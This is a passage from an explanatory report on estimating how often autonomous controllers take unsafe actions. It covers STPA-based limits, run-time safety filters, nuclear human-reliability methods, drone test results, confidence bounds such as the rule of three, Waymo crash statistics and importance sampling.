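A limit on p alone allows engineers to trade one danger for another. If they eliminated every needless emergency stop on clear and wet roads, failures to brake for hidden pedestrians could rise from one in 50 to about one in 45 without increasing p. This would prevent some rear-end collisions but injure more pedestrians.

Separate limits for each context prevent this. They can also be stricter where the harm is worse. The limits below are invented.

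| Context | Highest permitted unsafe-action probability | Example car | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Wet road | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Pedestrian hidden by a van | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | No, 20 times too high |

The car now gets a yes-or-no judgment for each context, and the team knows which context to work on. A car exactly at all three limits would have p ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as the example car. A limit on the average would therefore barely distinguish the two cars, even though one fails to brake for a hidden pedestrian 20 times as often as the other.

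These limits also partly answer Leveson's objection. If the list covers every context and the car stays within each limit, p cannot exceed the largest limit, 10⁻³, however often each context occurs. That bound is nearly 50 times weaker than the 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ that engineers could claim if they knew those frequencies. Engineers also still need to know how conditions vary within a context, such as how many of the hidden pedestrians appear at dusk.

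Someone also has to justify each probability limit. STPA can show that failing to brake is unsafe, but it gives no basis for calling one failure in 1,000 acceptable.

### Removing the randomness

Another option is to change the controller so that it can obey a flat prohibition, most easily by making it always take its most probable action. The imaginary Autobrake network, which brakes with probability 0.98 at 130 knots, would then always brake at that speed if its sensor readings were identical each time. But a network that withheld the brakes with probability 0.55 would then withhold them on every landing. The change also doesn't prevent failures that come from the sensors.

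A run-time filter is a more selective solution. It checks each command from the network before it reaches the machine and replaces any that would break a safety constraint. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) presents an STPA of such a system for a hypothetical flight test. A neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a pilot, and the filter keeps the two aircraft apart and the wingman inside the permitted airspace.

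If a command satisfies these constraints, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it chooses the closest command that does, by solving

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 for every safety margin h

Here u_des is the network's command and u is the command the aircraft receives. The margin h could be the distance to the lead aircraft minus the required minimum, and dh/dt is how fast that margin changes under command u. α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

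Suppose α(h) = 0.1h per second and, for simplicity, that the command sets the closing speed directly. The wingman may then close at up to 30 metres per second when it has 300 metres to spare, but at no more than 5 metres per second when it has 50. If the network outputs 40 in the second case, the filter sends 5. Real aircraft cannot change speed instantly, so engineers also have to exclude states in which the wingman still has room but is closing too fast for any available command to prevent a violation.

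With a perfect filter, the network can still choose at random, but no unsafe command that the filter covers reaches the aircraft. A "must not" constraint then makes sense again for a stochastic policy. The filter has to detect unsafe commands from the available data, which is feasible in the flight test because both aircraft report their positions. A filter for the invented car could not detect a hidden pedestrian unless it had a better sensor than the network.

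Hobbs and colleagues also list "soft" constraints that the filter does not enforce, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash. Passing through it quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can lead to a loss of control. The network learns to respect these constraints in training, and a safety pilot on board decides when to intervene. A separate monitor also hands control to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as those on speed or angle of attack. Senczyszyn and colleagues consider such protective layers effective against known hazards but weak against behaviour the designers did not foresee.

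Even for known hazards, a filter can miss an unsafe command or replace a safe one. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want designers to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error. If a network sends unsafe commands with probability 0.02 and the filter misses one in 1,000 of them, the probability that an unsafe command reaches the machine is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The miss rate has to be measured on the kinds of unsafe commands this network sends, which may differ from those engineers write for a test. The planned flights include both kinds of command, with a scripted controller on some flights and the neural network on others.

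## Who has already put probabilities on unsafe actions, and what did they find?

Nuclear engineers were estimating the probability of unsafe actions by human controllers long before neural networks controlled machines. Later studies cover conventional software, ships, a level crossing, electric aircraft and a learned drone policy. Their results are hard to compare because some of the numbers come from records or test runs and others from expert opinion.

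### Operators in a nuclear control room

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes so that engineers can include those mistakes in a plant's overall risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published one such method, ATHEANA, in *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000). ATHEANA defines unsafe actions in a way that resembles the definition of UCAs. They occur when plant staff make the plant less safe by doing something inappropriate or failing to do something necessary, such as switching off running equipment or starting equipment too late.

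Most earlier methods estimated the chance of an error under the conditions typical of an accident. ATHEANA concentrates on situations that mislead operators, which the NRC calls error-forcing contexts. These combine plant conditions, such as a faulty gauge, with influences on people's performance, such as gaps in training or a heavy workload.

The NRC describes the calculation in words. In symbols, for one context and one unsafe action, it is

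P(uncorrected unsafe action) = P(E) × P(A | E) × P(N | E, A)

E means that the error-forcing context arises during a given accident, A means that the operators take the unsafe action, and N means that nobody corrects it in time (usually before the reactor core is damaged). The three factors match those in the formula for h: the weight of the context, the chance of an unsafe action in that context, and the chance that a hazard follows.

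Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reactor is leaking coolant and that in 1% of such accidents a faulty gauge shows plenty of water. If operators who see this gauge switch off the emergency water with probability 0.2, and then fail to switch it back on in time with probability 0.5, the probability of the whole sequence after a leak is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. The NRC insists that analysts estimate recovery for the same context as the original error, because the gauge that caused the mistake is still wrong. Replacing the 0.5 with a general figure for uncorrected mistakes, say 0.05, would make the result ten times lower. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators restricted the flow of emergency cooling water for several hours despite contradictory readings.

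To estimate the likelihood of plant conditions, the NRC prefers statistics from operating experience, then engineering calculations, then experts' numerical estimates, and finally verbal judgments that analysts have to turn into numbers. Operating records may show how often a gauge fails, but they are much less useful for estimating how readily a crew will believe it. *NUREG-1624, Revision 1* (1999) includes a similar point from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviewed the method before publication. The committee thought that analysts could estimate the likelihood of plant conditions, but that the human influences were much harder to estimate and would require expert judgment. It thought the quantitative part "still needs significant development".

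One passage in the published guide supports them. The NRC notes that adding an influence such as fatigue to a context makes the context rarer but the unsafe action more likely, and it allows the product of these two probabilities to rise. Crews who are both tired and misled by the gauge are only some of the crews misled by it, so the product can't rise if the probabilities are consistent. If it does rise, the estimate made before adding fatigue was too low.

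NRC staff later developed a formal procedure for obtaining these probabilities from experts. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, calculates them from the ways people can fail to detect, understand, decide, act or coordinate. Analysts can test a frozen network on the same faulty gauge 100,000 times and count its mistakes, which they can't do with a human crew.

### Programmers' mistakes

BAHAMAS, a method from researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, extends human reliability analysis from the people who operate a plant to the people who write its software. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A novel approach for software reliability analysis of digital instrumentation and control*, assume that software failures start as human errors during development. This lets analysts estimate a failure probability with little or no test data.

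*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent version in detail. This version uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items with arrows pointing to it. The arrows lead from human errors and reviews to the defects that remain in the software, and from those defects to unsafe control actions.

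Shorthill and colleagues divide development into six stages, from concept to maintenance, list the tasks in each, and assign every task a probability of human error. They found no method designed for software developers, so they took these probabilities from a handbook on nuclear plant operators. For example, the chance of leaving something out of a task has a median of 0.003. They treat misunderstanding the purpose of a project as equivalent to misdiagnosing an emergency in a control room, which has a median probability of 0.0001 and an upper estimate 30 times as high. They add up the probabilities for the tasks in a stage to get the probability that the stage introduces defects.

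The next calculation concerns which defects survive review. Historical records of about 5,100 defects show how common each of eight types is. Among those that testers found, for instance, 52% were algorithm defects. If a stage has introduced defects, the probability that a given type remains is

G × e^(−4TR)

where G is the usual share of that type, T is the share of recommended checks that the reviewers covered, and R is the average number of reviews.

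If the testing stage introduces defects with probability 0.02 and the reviewers make every recommended check once, the probability of a remaining algorithm defect is 0.02 × 0.52 × e⁻⁴, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. A second full review reduces it to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 55 times lower. That reduction comes from the assumed formula, and nobody has observed it in this software. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that another formula might be better and that their uncertainty ranges do not account for the choice of formula.

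The last step converts defects into UCAs:

P(UCA of type x) = sum of P(UCA of type x | defect type i) × P(defect type i) over all i

The laboratory's researchers estimated the conditional probabilities by reviewing old defect reports and judging which of the four UCA types each defect would cause. For algorithm defects, the four probabilities are 0.217, 0.525, 0.124 and 0.134. For documentation defects, all four are 0.25 ± 0.25, which amounts to having no information.

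Idaho National Laboratory's *Software Failure Modes* states that this step assumes every remaining defect becomes active. In practice, a defect causes trouble only when the right input arrives. BAHAMAS has no context distribution, in the terms used for p, so it would count a programming error that disables an aircraft's brakes only on flooded runways as much as one that disables them on every landing.

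### The reactor-trip figures

The best-known case study is of a digital reactor trip system, which shuts down a reactor when readings pass a safety limit. The system has four divisions that do the same job, so the main worry is a software fault that disables several at once. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021) began with a fault tree of the hardware. They then identified UCAs with an adapted STPA and added those that could cause the event at the top of the tree as possible software failures. They estimated the software probabilities with BAHAMAS and took the hardware probabilities from earlier publications.

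| Event | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Software failure of a single bistable processor, which compares readings with the limits | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared software failure of these processors in one division | 2.320 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shared software failure of these processors in all four divisions | 8.494 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure of the whole digital trip system | 1.270 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure of an older two-division analogue system | 4.288 × 10⁻⁶ |

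By these figures, the digital system fails about 30% as often as the analogue one, although Zhang and colleagues put the ratio at about 50%. The main cause of failure is control rods sticking mechanically, and shared software faults contribute little. Yet the shared failure in all four divisions is more probable than failure of the whole system, so the fault tree must include another way to shut down the reactor.

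The case study used an earlier version of BAHAMAS. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) explains that this version took the failure probability of similar existing systems and scaled it according to how the quality of the system's development compared with theirs. Shorthill and colleagues reported in 2021 that the results agreed with published values. This agreement is weak support for the method, because the calculation started from figures for existing systems.

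Counts of real failures would be better evidence, but the records are not yet good enough. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) reviewed 1,580 reports of safety-significant events at US plants from 2016 to 2023 and found 43 that involved digital control systems, 20 of them related to software. A broader industry database contained 178 software-related failures from 1997 to 2023, but 61% of these had no known cause. Neither source consistently recorded how many devices were in use, for how long, or how often the plant had called on them, so engineers can't convert the counts into failure rates or probabilities.

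BAHAMAS would be of limited use for a learned policy even with better records. A network can fail to apply the brakes even if every programmer did their job correctly, because nobody wrote that behaviour. The laboratory's 2024 report has a separate method for control systems that include machine learning.

### Networks for ships

*Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (2020) outlines a framework in which analysts use STPA to identify hazards and their causes, then build a Bayesian network from the results. The aim is for the ship's control system to use the network while under way to account for risk in its decisions.

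A network of this kind can give a different probability for each situation. Suppose a ship fails to turn away from another vessel with probability 0.001 in clear weather and 0.01 in fog, and fog is present 10% of the time. The average is 0.0019. Once the ship detects fog, the estimate rises to 0.01, and the control system might slow down in response. (These numbers are invented.)

Analysts can use STPA to work out that fog belongs in the network and what it affects, but the 0.001 and the 0.01 have to come from data, simulation or experts. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* acknowledges that operators have little experience with autonomous ships and that engineers have limited means of verifying their safety, so data will be scarce at first.

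### Trains at a level crossing

Simulation can provide such probabilities when there are no records. *Prioritizing Scenarios based on STAMP/STPA Using Statistical Model Checking* (2020) uses it for a railway level crossing, where a controller lowers the barriers when it detects an approaching train. The aim was to rank scenarios, because STPA can produce more of them than a team can test.

In *Risk Analysis of Scenarios based on STAMP/STPA Using Statistical Model Checking*, Tsuji, Takai and colleagues (2020) translated the control structure into automata, simple models that move between a fixed set of states. These represented the sensors, the barriers, and the controller's rules and process model. Another automaton detected when a scenario occurred. They then simulated the whole model repeatedly to estimate the probability of each scenario, a technique known as statistical model checking.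 They multiplied each probability by a severity score to get a risk value.

| Scenario | Probability (95% interval) | Severity | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller mistakes one train for another, detects a fault and keeps the alarm sounding | 0.00487 to 0.00687 | 2 | 0.00974 to 0.01374 |
| The controller concludes that a train has reversed and stops the alarm, and the train crosses with the barriers up | 0.00597 to 0.00797 | 3 | 0.01791 to 0.02391 |
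| One train leaves the crossing, the controller misses another close behind, and that train crosses with the barriers up | 0 to 0.00199 | 3 | 0 to 0.00597 |

The reversing scenario ranks highest, but the simulations alone do not show that it is more common than the continuing alarm, because the two probability intervals overlap. It ranks clearly higher only when the probabilities are multiplied by the severity scores, which the researchers assumed.

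They also assumed how often trains run. This assumption matters a great deal because the controller follows fixed rules and makes these mistakes only when trains arrive in certain orders. The randomness in p therefore comes mainly from the context distribution, whereas with a stochastic policy some of it comes from the controller.

Tsuji and colleagues showed that the scenario with two trains close together cannot happen. They used ordinary model checking, which searches the possible states of a model instead of sampling them. Simulation could show only that the scenario's probability was below about 0.002.

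### Experts' scores for electric aircraft

El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, also used repeated random simulation to rank STPA results, but they simulated something quite different. Their STPA covered the operation of electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, and it produced 318 UCAs, too many for the team to deal with at once.

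The analysts gave each UCA a severity value based on the worst loss it could cause. Representatives of the regulator, the air traffic service, an aircraft operator and a company that manages landing sites had agreed these values in workshops, from 1 for a slightly degraded flight to 20 for the death of everyone involved. In one UCA, an aerodrome tells an aircraft with a nearly empty battery to hold for too long before landing. The aircraft could crash, so the UCA scores 20. The analysts also rated the influence of the controller that issues each command. Other experts scored how critical each UCA was, how well people could control it and how easily they could detect it.

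El Badaoui and colleagues then used a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculated the results many times with randomly varied expert scores, to see how much the ranking depended on those scores. They ended up with 110 high-priority UCAs, about a third of the total.

If a UCA stays near the top in 95% of these simulation runs, its rank does not depend much on small disagreements between experts. The UCA may still almost never occur, because the simulations do not model aircraft, pilots or controllers. More runs would add no information about how often anyone holds an aircraft for too long. Leveson might still prefer this method to an invented likelihood, and it is a reasonable way to decide what to work on first.

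### A learned drone policy

Senczyszyn and colleagues are the only ones in this group who ran a learned policy and counted the results. Their method, RL-STPA, keeps the first step of STPA but divides the mission into phases instead of modeling the control structure. The network still learns the whole mission at once, and the engineers test it on one phase at a time.

Their simulated drone, modelled on a small quadcopter, the Crazyflie 2.0, has to carry a package through a forest, using a laser scanner to sense obstacles. It must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and deliver the package within half a metre of the target. After the network had trained for 20 million time steps, Senczyszyn and colleagues examined its successful flights and divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report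 results for obstacle avoidance, where they identified four UCAs.

| Type of UCA | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Takes no avoiding action as it approaches an obstacle |
| Provided | Takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Takes avoiding action too late to pass safely |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough to keep a safe distance |

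The last UCA is in an odd place, since Leveson and Thomas put commands of the wrong strength under "provided".

In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach the same distance on the other side. With one tree, the success rate fell as the wind rose.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
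| 18 | 40% |

The confidence bounds are wide, with 20 flights in still air and 20 in the 9-metre-per-second wind, but the fall from 100% to 55% is too large to be due to chance. The retraining for stronger winds took 3 million steps at each wind level, but Senczyszyn and colleagues have not reported whether it helped.

These success rates can't be converted directly into UCA probabilities, because they include as successes flights that passed too close to the tree, which is the first hazard on the researchers' own list. If every flight that enters a hazard is unsafe, the drone's failure rate in still air was above zero, and the conclusion that it is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second is based on the wrong count. The laser scanner measured the distance to the tree throughout, so the researchers could have counted the unsafe flights from the same data.

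The researchers also assigned failures to UCAs by examining the flight paths afterwards. They put failures from avoiding action that was too strong under the last UCA in their list, although its wording covers only action that is too weak. They did not report how many of the drone's individual decisions were unsafe. A failed flight counts as one failure whether it contained one unsafe decision or 50, and a flight in which the drone gets through counts as none even if some of its decisions were unsafe.

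Senczyszyn and colleagues also did not estimate how often each wind speed occurs. If the five wind speeds in the table made up 40%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2% of flights, the overall failure rate would be 5.8%, and more than half of the failures would happen in the 9-metre-per-second wind. The same network would have a different failure rate in a windier forest. They warn that their tests may miss rare failures and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator can't reproduce.

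### What was measured

The attempts that report figures obtained the two ingredients of p in very different ways, when they obtained them at all.

| Attempt | Controller | How often contexts occur | How likely an unsafe action is in a context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATHEANA | Plant operators | Operating records where possible, otherwise calculation or experts | Largely expert judgment |
| BAHAMAS | Conventional software | Left out | Modelled from human error rates, reviews and past defects |
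| Tsuji and colleagues | Level-crossing controller with fixed rules | Assumed train frequency | Simulated from a model of the rules |
| El Badaoui and colleagues | People and organisations that operate aircraft | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Learned drone policy | Not estimated | Measured indirectly, as failed flights in each wind |

Only the drone figures and Gross and Spieker's exact probabilities for video games come from the behaviour of a learned policy, and Gross and Spieker did not use a hazard analysis to decide which outcomes were unsafe. None of these researchers took a list of UCAs, checked each decision of a learned policy against it and weighted the results by how often each context occurs. Doing this for the drone would mostly mean writing the UCAs precisely enough for a program to recognise them, since the simulator can already supply as many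 flights as time allows.

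## How much can ordinary random testing show?

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw contexts at random from the context distribution, run the controller once in each, and count the unsafe actions. Engineers call this Monte Carlo estimation. If k of n tests end in an unsafe action, the estimate is

p̂ = k/n

The estimate is right on average, but any one set of tests will miss the true value by some amount. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

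√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rare event, the useful figure is the relative error, which is this error divided by p. When p is small, it is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of unsafe actions. A test expected to produce 100 unsafe actions therefore has a relative error of about 10%, however rare those actions are. In the braking example, p ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Tests | Unsafe actions expected | Relative standard error |
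|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 450,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 4.5 million | 100 | 10% |
| 450 million | 10,000 | 1% |

An estimate falls within one standard error of the truth only about two times in three. To come within 10% in 95% of repetitions, the team would need about 17 million tests. If the controller improves and p falls tenfold, the team needs ten times as many tests to estimate p with the same relative precision. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, calculate that a 1% relative error on a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ takes 10¹⁰ simulations.

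### When nothing goes wrong

Innes and Ramamoorthy also simulated a car that has to stop when the car ahead brakes abruptly. In 10,000 ordinary random runs it never crashed. The estimated crash probability is then 0, and the formula for the standard error also gives 0, as if the team were certain that the car could not crash.

An exact bound avoids this mistake. The usual one is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who proposed it in 1934. For an upper bound at 95% confidence, engineers look for the value of p at which k or fewer unsafe actions in n tests would have a probability of exactly 5%:

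sum of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over i = 0 to k = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests are the unsafe ones. If a team repeated the whole set of tests many times, the bound would be at or above the true p in at least 95% of the repetitions.

When k is 0, only one term of the sum is left, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is

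p ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per run is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Innes and Ramamoorthy's 10,000 runs without a crash, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴. At 99% confidence, it rises to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Engineers can also use the rule to plan a test. Showing that p is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without an unsafe action, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion, or nine and a half years at ten decisions a second. These numbers are minimums, because a single unsafe action raises the 3,000 to about 4,700, and a second raises it to about 6,300.

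A controller that meets the limit may still fail such a test. If its true p is a third of the limit, the team can expect one unsafe action in the planned tests, and the controller has only a 37% chance of completing them without one. To pass nine times in ten, its p has to be about one thirtieth of the limit. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note that each further test without a failure adds confidence, but that proving a black box has no failures could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

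### Twenty flights past a tree

Senczyszyn and colleagues flew a drone past a tree in five wind conditions, and the exact bound can be applied to their results. They state the number of flights for only two of the conditions, 20 in each. The table uses 20 for the other three as well, an assumption that fits the results because every success rate is a multiple of 5%.

| Wind (metres per second) | Failed flights | Estimated failure rate | Upper bound (one-sided 95%) |
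|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 2.25 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 4.5 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 21.6% |
| 9 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 65.3% |
| 18 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 78.3% |

At 4.5 metres per second, the strongest wind that Senczyszyn and colleagues called safe, the flights are compatible with a failure rate of more than one in five, and those in still air with a rate of one in eight. The data also can't show whether the drone does worse at 4.5 metres per second than in still air, because a drone with a 5% failure rate in both would get through 20 flights without a failure 36% of the time. The drone does perform worse at 9 metres per second, where the corresponding lower bound on its failure rate is 25.9%, above the upper bounds for all three lighter winds.

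Very little evidence therefore supports the label "safe". To show a failure rate below 1% in one wind condition, the team would need 299 flights with no failures, or 473 with one failure. The drone exists only in a simulator, so a few hundred more flights would have taken little effort. Even then, the bound would apply only to flights past that tree from that starting distance.

The 95% confidence also holds for each bound in the table separately, so the chance that at least one of the five is too low can be as high as 25%. A team that wants 95% confidence in all five together can calculate each at 99%, which raises the bound for still air to 20.6%. The same applies to separate limits for each context, so adding contexts increases the number of tests needed for each one as well as the total.

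### The limit on ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem long before learned policies. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the figure as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that software met the requirement.

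They assume that the software has run for a time t₀ without failing and that the observer started with no opinion about its reliability. The probability that it will run for a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, about 114,000 years. An observer can claim more only if they start with a strong belief that the software is good, and they would have to justify that belief.

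In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years when testing a single copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. A test that would seldom reject a good system or accept one ten times worse needs three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

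Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely in service and whose actions engineers can test quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time before a failure would fall to 1.3 years. They thought this was little help for flight control, where a computer handles ten or more inputs a second.

Some learned controllers do fall under the exception. The imaginary Autobrake network makes one choice per landing. If simulating a touchdown took a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers could run 3 billion of them in three and a half days. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per landing would then be feasible in the simulator, and the difficulty would be determining whether the simulated landings resemble real ones.

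According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) contains the best-known calculation for cars. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record 96 deaths over 8.8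 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before release, for injuries as well as deaths. For injuries, a few million miles would be enough only if none occurred during the test.

Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several US cities, has since reported that its cars drove 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

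| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

The mileage is easily enough for all three outcomes. The last row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. An exact upper bound on a count of three is 7.8, or 0.035 per million miles, which is less than a sixth of the human rate. In September 2026 Waymo extended the comparison to more than 270 million miles and put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

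The data become sparse when split by city. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its table shows a 100% reduction in each.

| City | Miles (millions) | Upper bound for Waymo, by the rule of three | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.06 per million | 0.15 per million |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.19 per million | 0.17 per million |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.56 per million | 0.23 per million |

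The bound is below the human rate only in Los Angeles. The strength of the evidence also varies by type of crash. Waymo had six crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 81, a difference far too large to be chance. It had eight head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 11, and Waymo does not mark that difference as statistically significant.

Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes as a separate outcome because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if a fleet caused none over that distance, the result would show only that it was about as safe as the average driver. Showing that it was ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

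Kalra and Paddock were also right that the evidence would come after deployment. Waymo gathered most of it by carrying passengers, after deciding by other means that its cars were safe enough. The evidence concerns crashes, so it doesn't give a value for p.

### Dependent tests

The formulas assume that tests are independent, but successive decisions on a drive are not. If each stretch of 1,000 decisions stays in one context, as in the earlier extreme case, 4.5 million decisions make up only 4,500 stretches, and about four or five of those contain a hidden pedestrian. The relative error is then about 44% instead of the 10% the formulas predict, and reducing it to 10% would take 19 times as many decisions.

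A confidence bound is affected more. If the team logs a million decisions in such stretches, there is a 37% chance that no hidden pedestrian appears. The team would then see about two unsafe actions and calculate a bound near 6 × 10⁻⁶, less than a third of the true p. The bound is therefore too low in more than a third of cases, although its nominal error rate is 5%.

In a simulator, the remedy is to start every test in a newly drawn context. On the road, engineers can count whole journeys as safe or unsafe, if one journey has little bearing on the next. Both remedies require more testing for each data point.

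Counting errors also matter more when the event is rare. If the program that checks the car's actions wrongly flags one safe decision in 100,000 as unsafe, it adds 10⁻⁵ to an estimate that should be 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

### Stopping, repairing and retraining

Suppose a team plans 299 flights and will accept a drone if none of them fails. A drone that fails on exactly 1% of flights has a 5% chance of passing. One flight fails, and the team adds 174 more because one failure in 473 flights would also bound the failure rate below 1%. Each calculation is correct separately, but the drone now has two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing is 7.6%. A second extension, to 628 flights with two failures allowed, raises that to 9.3%. The team can avoid this by fixing its stopping rule beforehand and calculating the error for the whole rule. Butler and Finelli's tests, for example, end after a number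 of failures chosen in advance.

Repairs are harder to handle. Fixing the cause of a failure produces a different system, so testers can't just leave the failure out of the count and keep the earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures after the fix can rule this out. Statistical models can predict reliability from a history of failures and repairs, but they also need long tests. In one command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testers find and fix the faults that show up often first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the software less.

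Old evidence is even harder to reuse with a neural network, because retraining can change all its weights at once. After training in strong wind, a drone may fly differently in still air. In Senczyszyn and colleagues' method, the team retrains and retests the network until the results meet the mission's objectives, which also creates more chances to pass by luck. If each retrained version still fails on 1% of flights and takes the 299-flight test, the probability that at least one of 14 versions passes is 51%. Retesting the chosen version in conditions that the team did not use to select it removes the advantage of these repeated attempts.

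Waymo's figures combine all its software versions, because dividing the miles further would reduce statistical power. The result describes an average of past versions and applies to the current one only if the updates have not made the cars worse. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles in three months. If a single version drove all of them without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.06 per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate. At that pace, one unchanged version would need more than 16 months to drive the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock called for.

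## How can very rare unsafe actions be estimated with fewer runs?

Most random tests cover situations where unsafe actions are very rare. Of 4.5 million random tests of the car with the learned emergency brake, about 4.45 million take place on a clear road and produce four or five unsafe actions. Only about 4,500 involve a hidden pedestrian, and they produce 90. Engineers can use fewer runs if they test dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and then correct the estimate for the difference, a technique called importance sampling.

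### Reweighting the tests

Let x stand for everything that chance decides in one test, such as the context, the sensor noise and the network's choice. Let m(x) be the probability of x in real use, and let z(x) be 1 if the test ends in an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. Then p is the sum of m(x)z(x) over all x. The testers draw x from another distribution g(x), the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves p unchanged:

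p = sum of g(x) × [m(x)/g(x)] × z(x)

The ratio in brackets is the weight of the test, w(x). The estimate from n tests is therefore the average of the weighted results:

p̂ = (1/n) × sum of w(xᵢ)z(xᵢ)

If hidden pedestrians appear 100 times as often in the tests as on the road, each unsafe action involving one counts as a hundredth of an unsafe action. For this estimate to be right on average, the test distribution, called the proposal, must give some probability to every failure that could happen in use (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

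The choice of proposal affects how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to the next. Its variance is

(1/n) × [sum of m(x)²z(x)/g(x) − p²]

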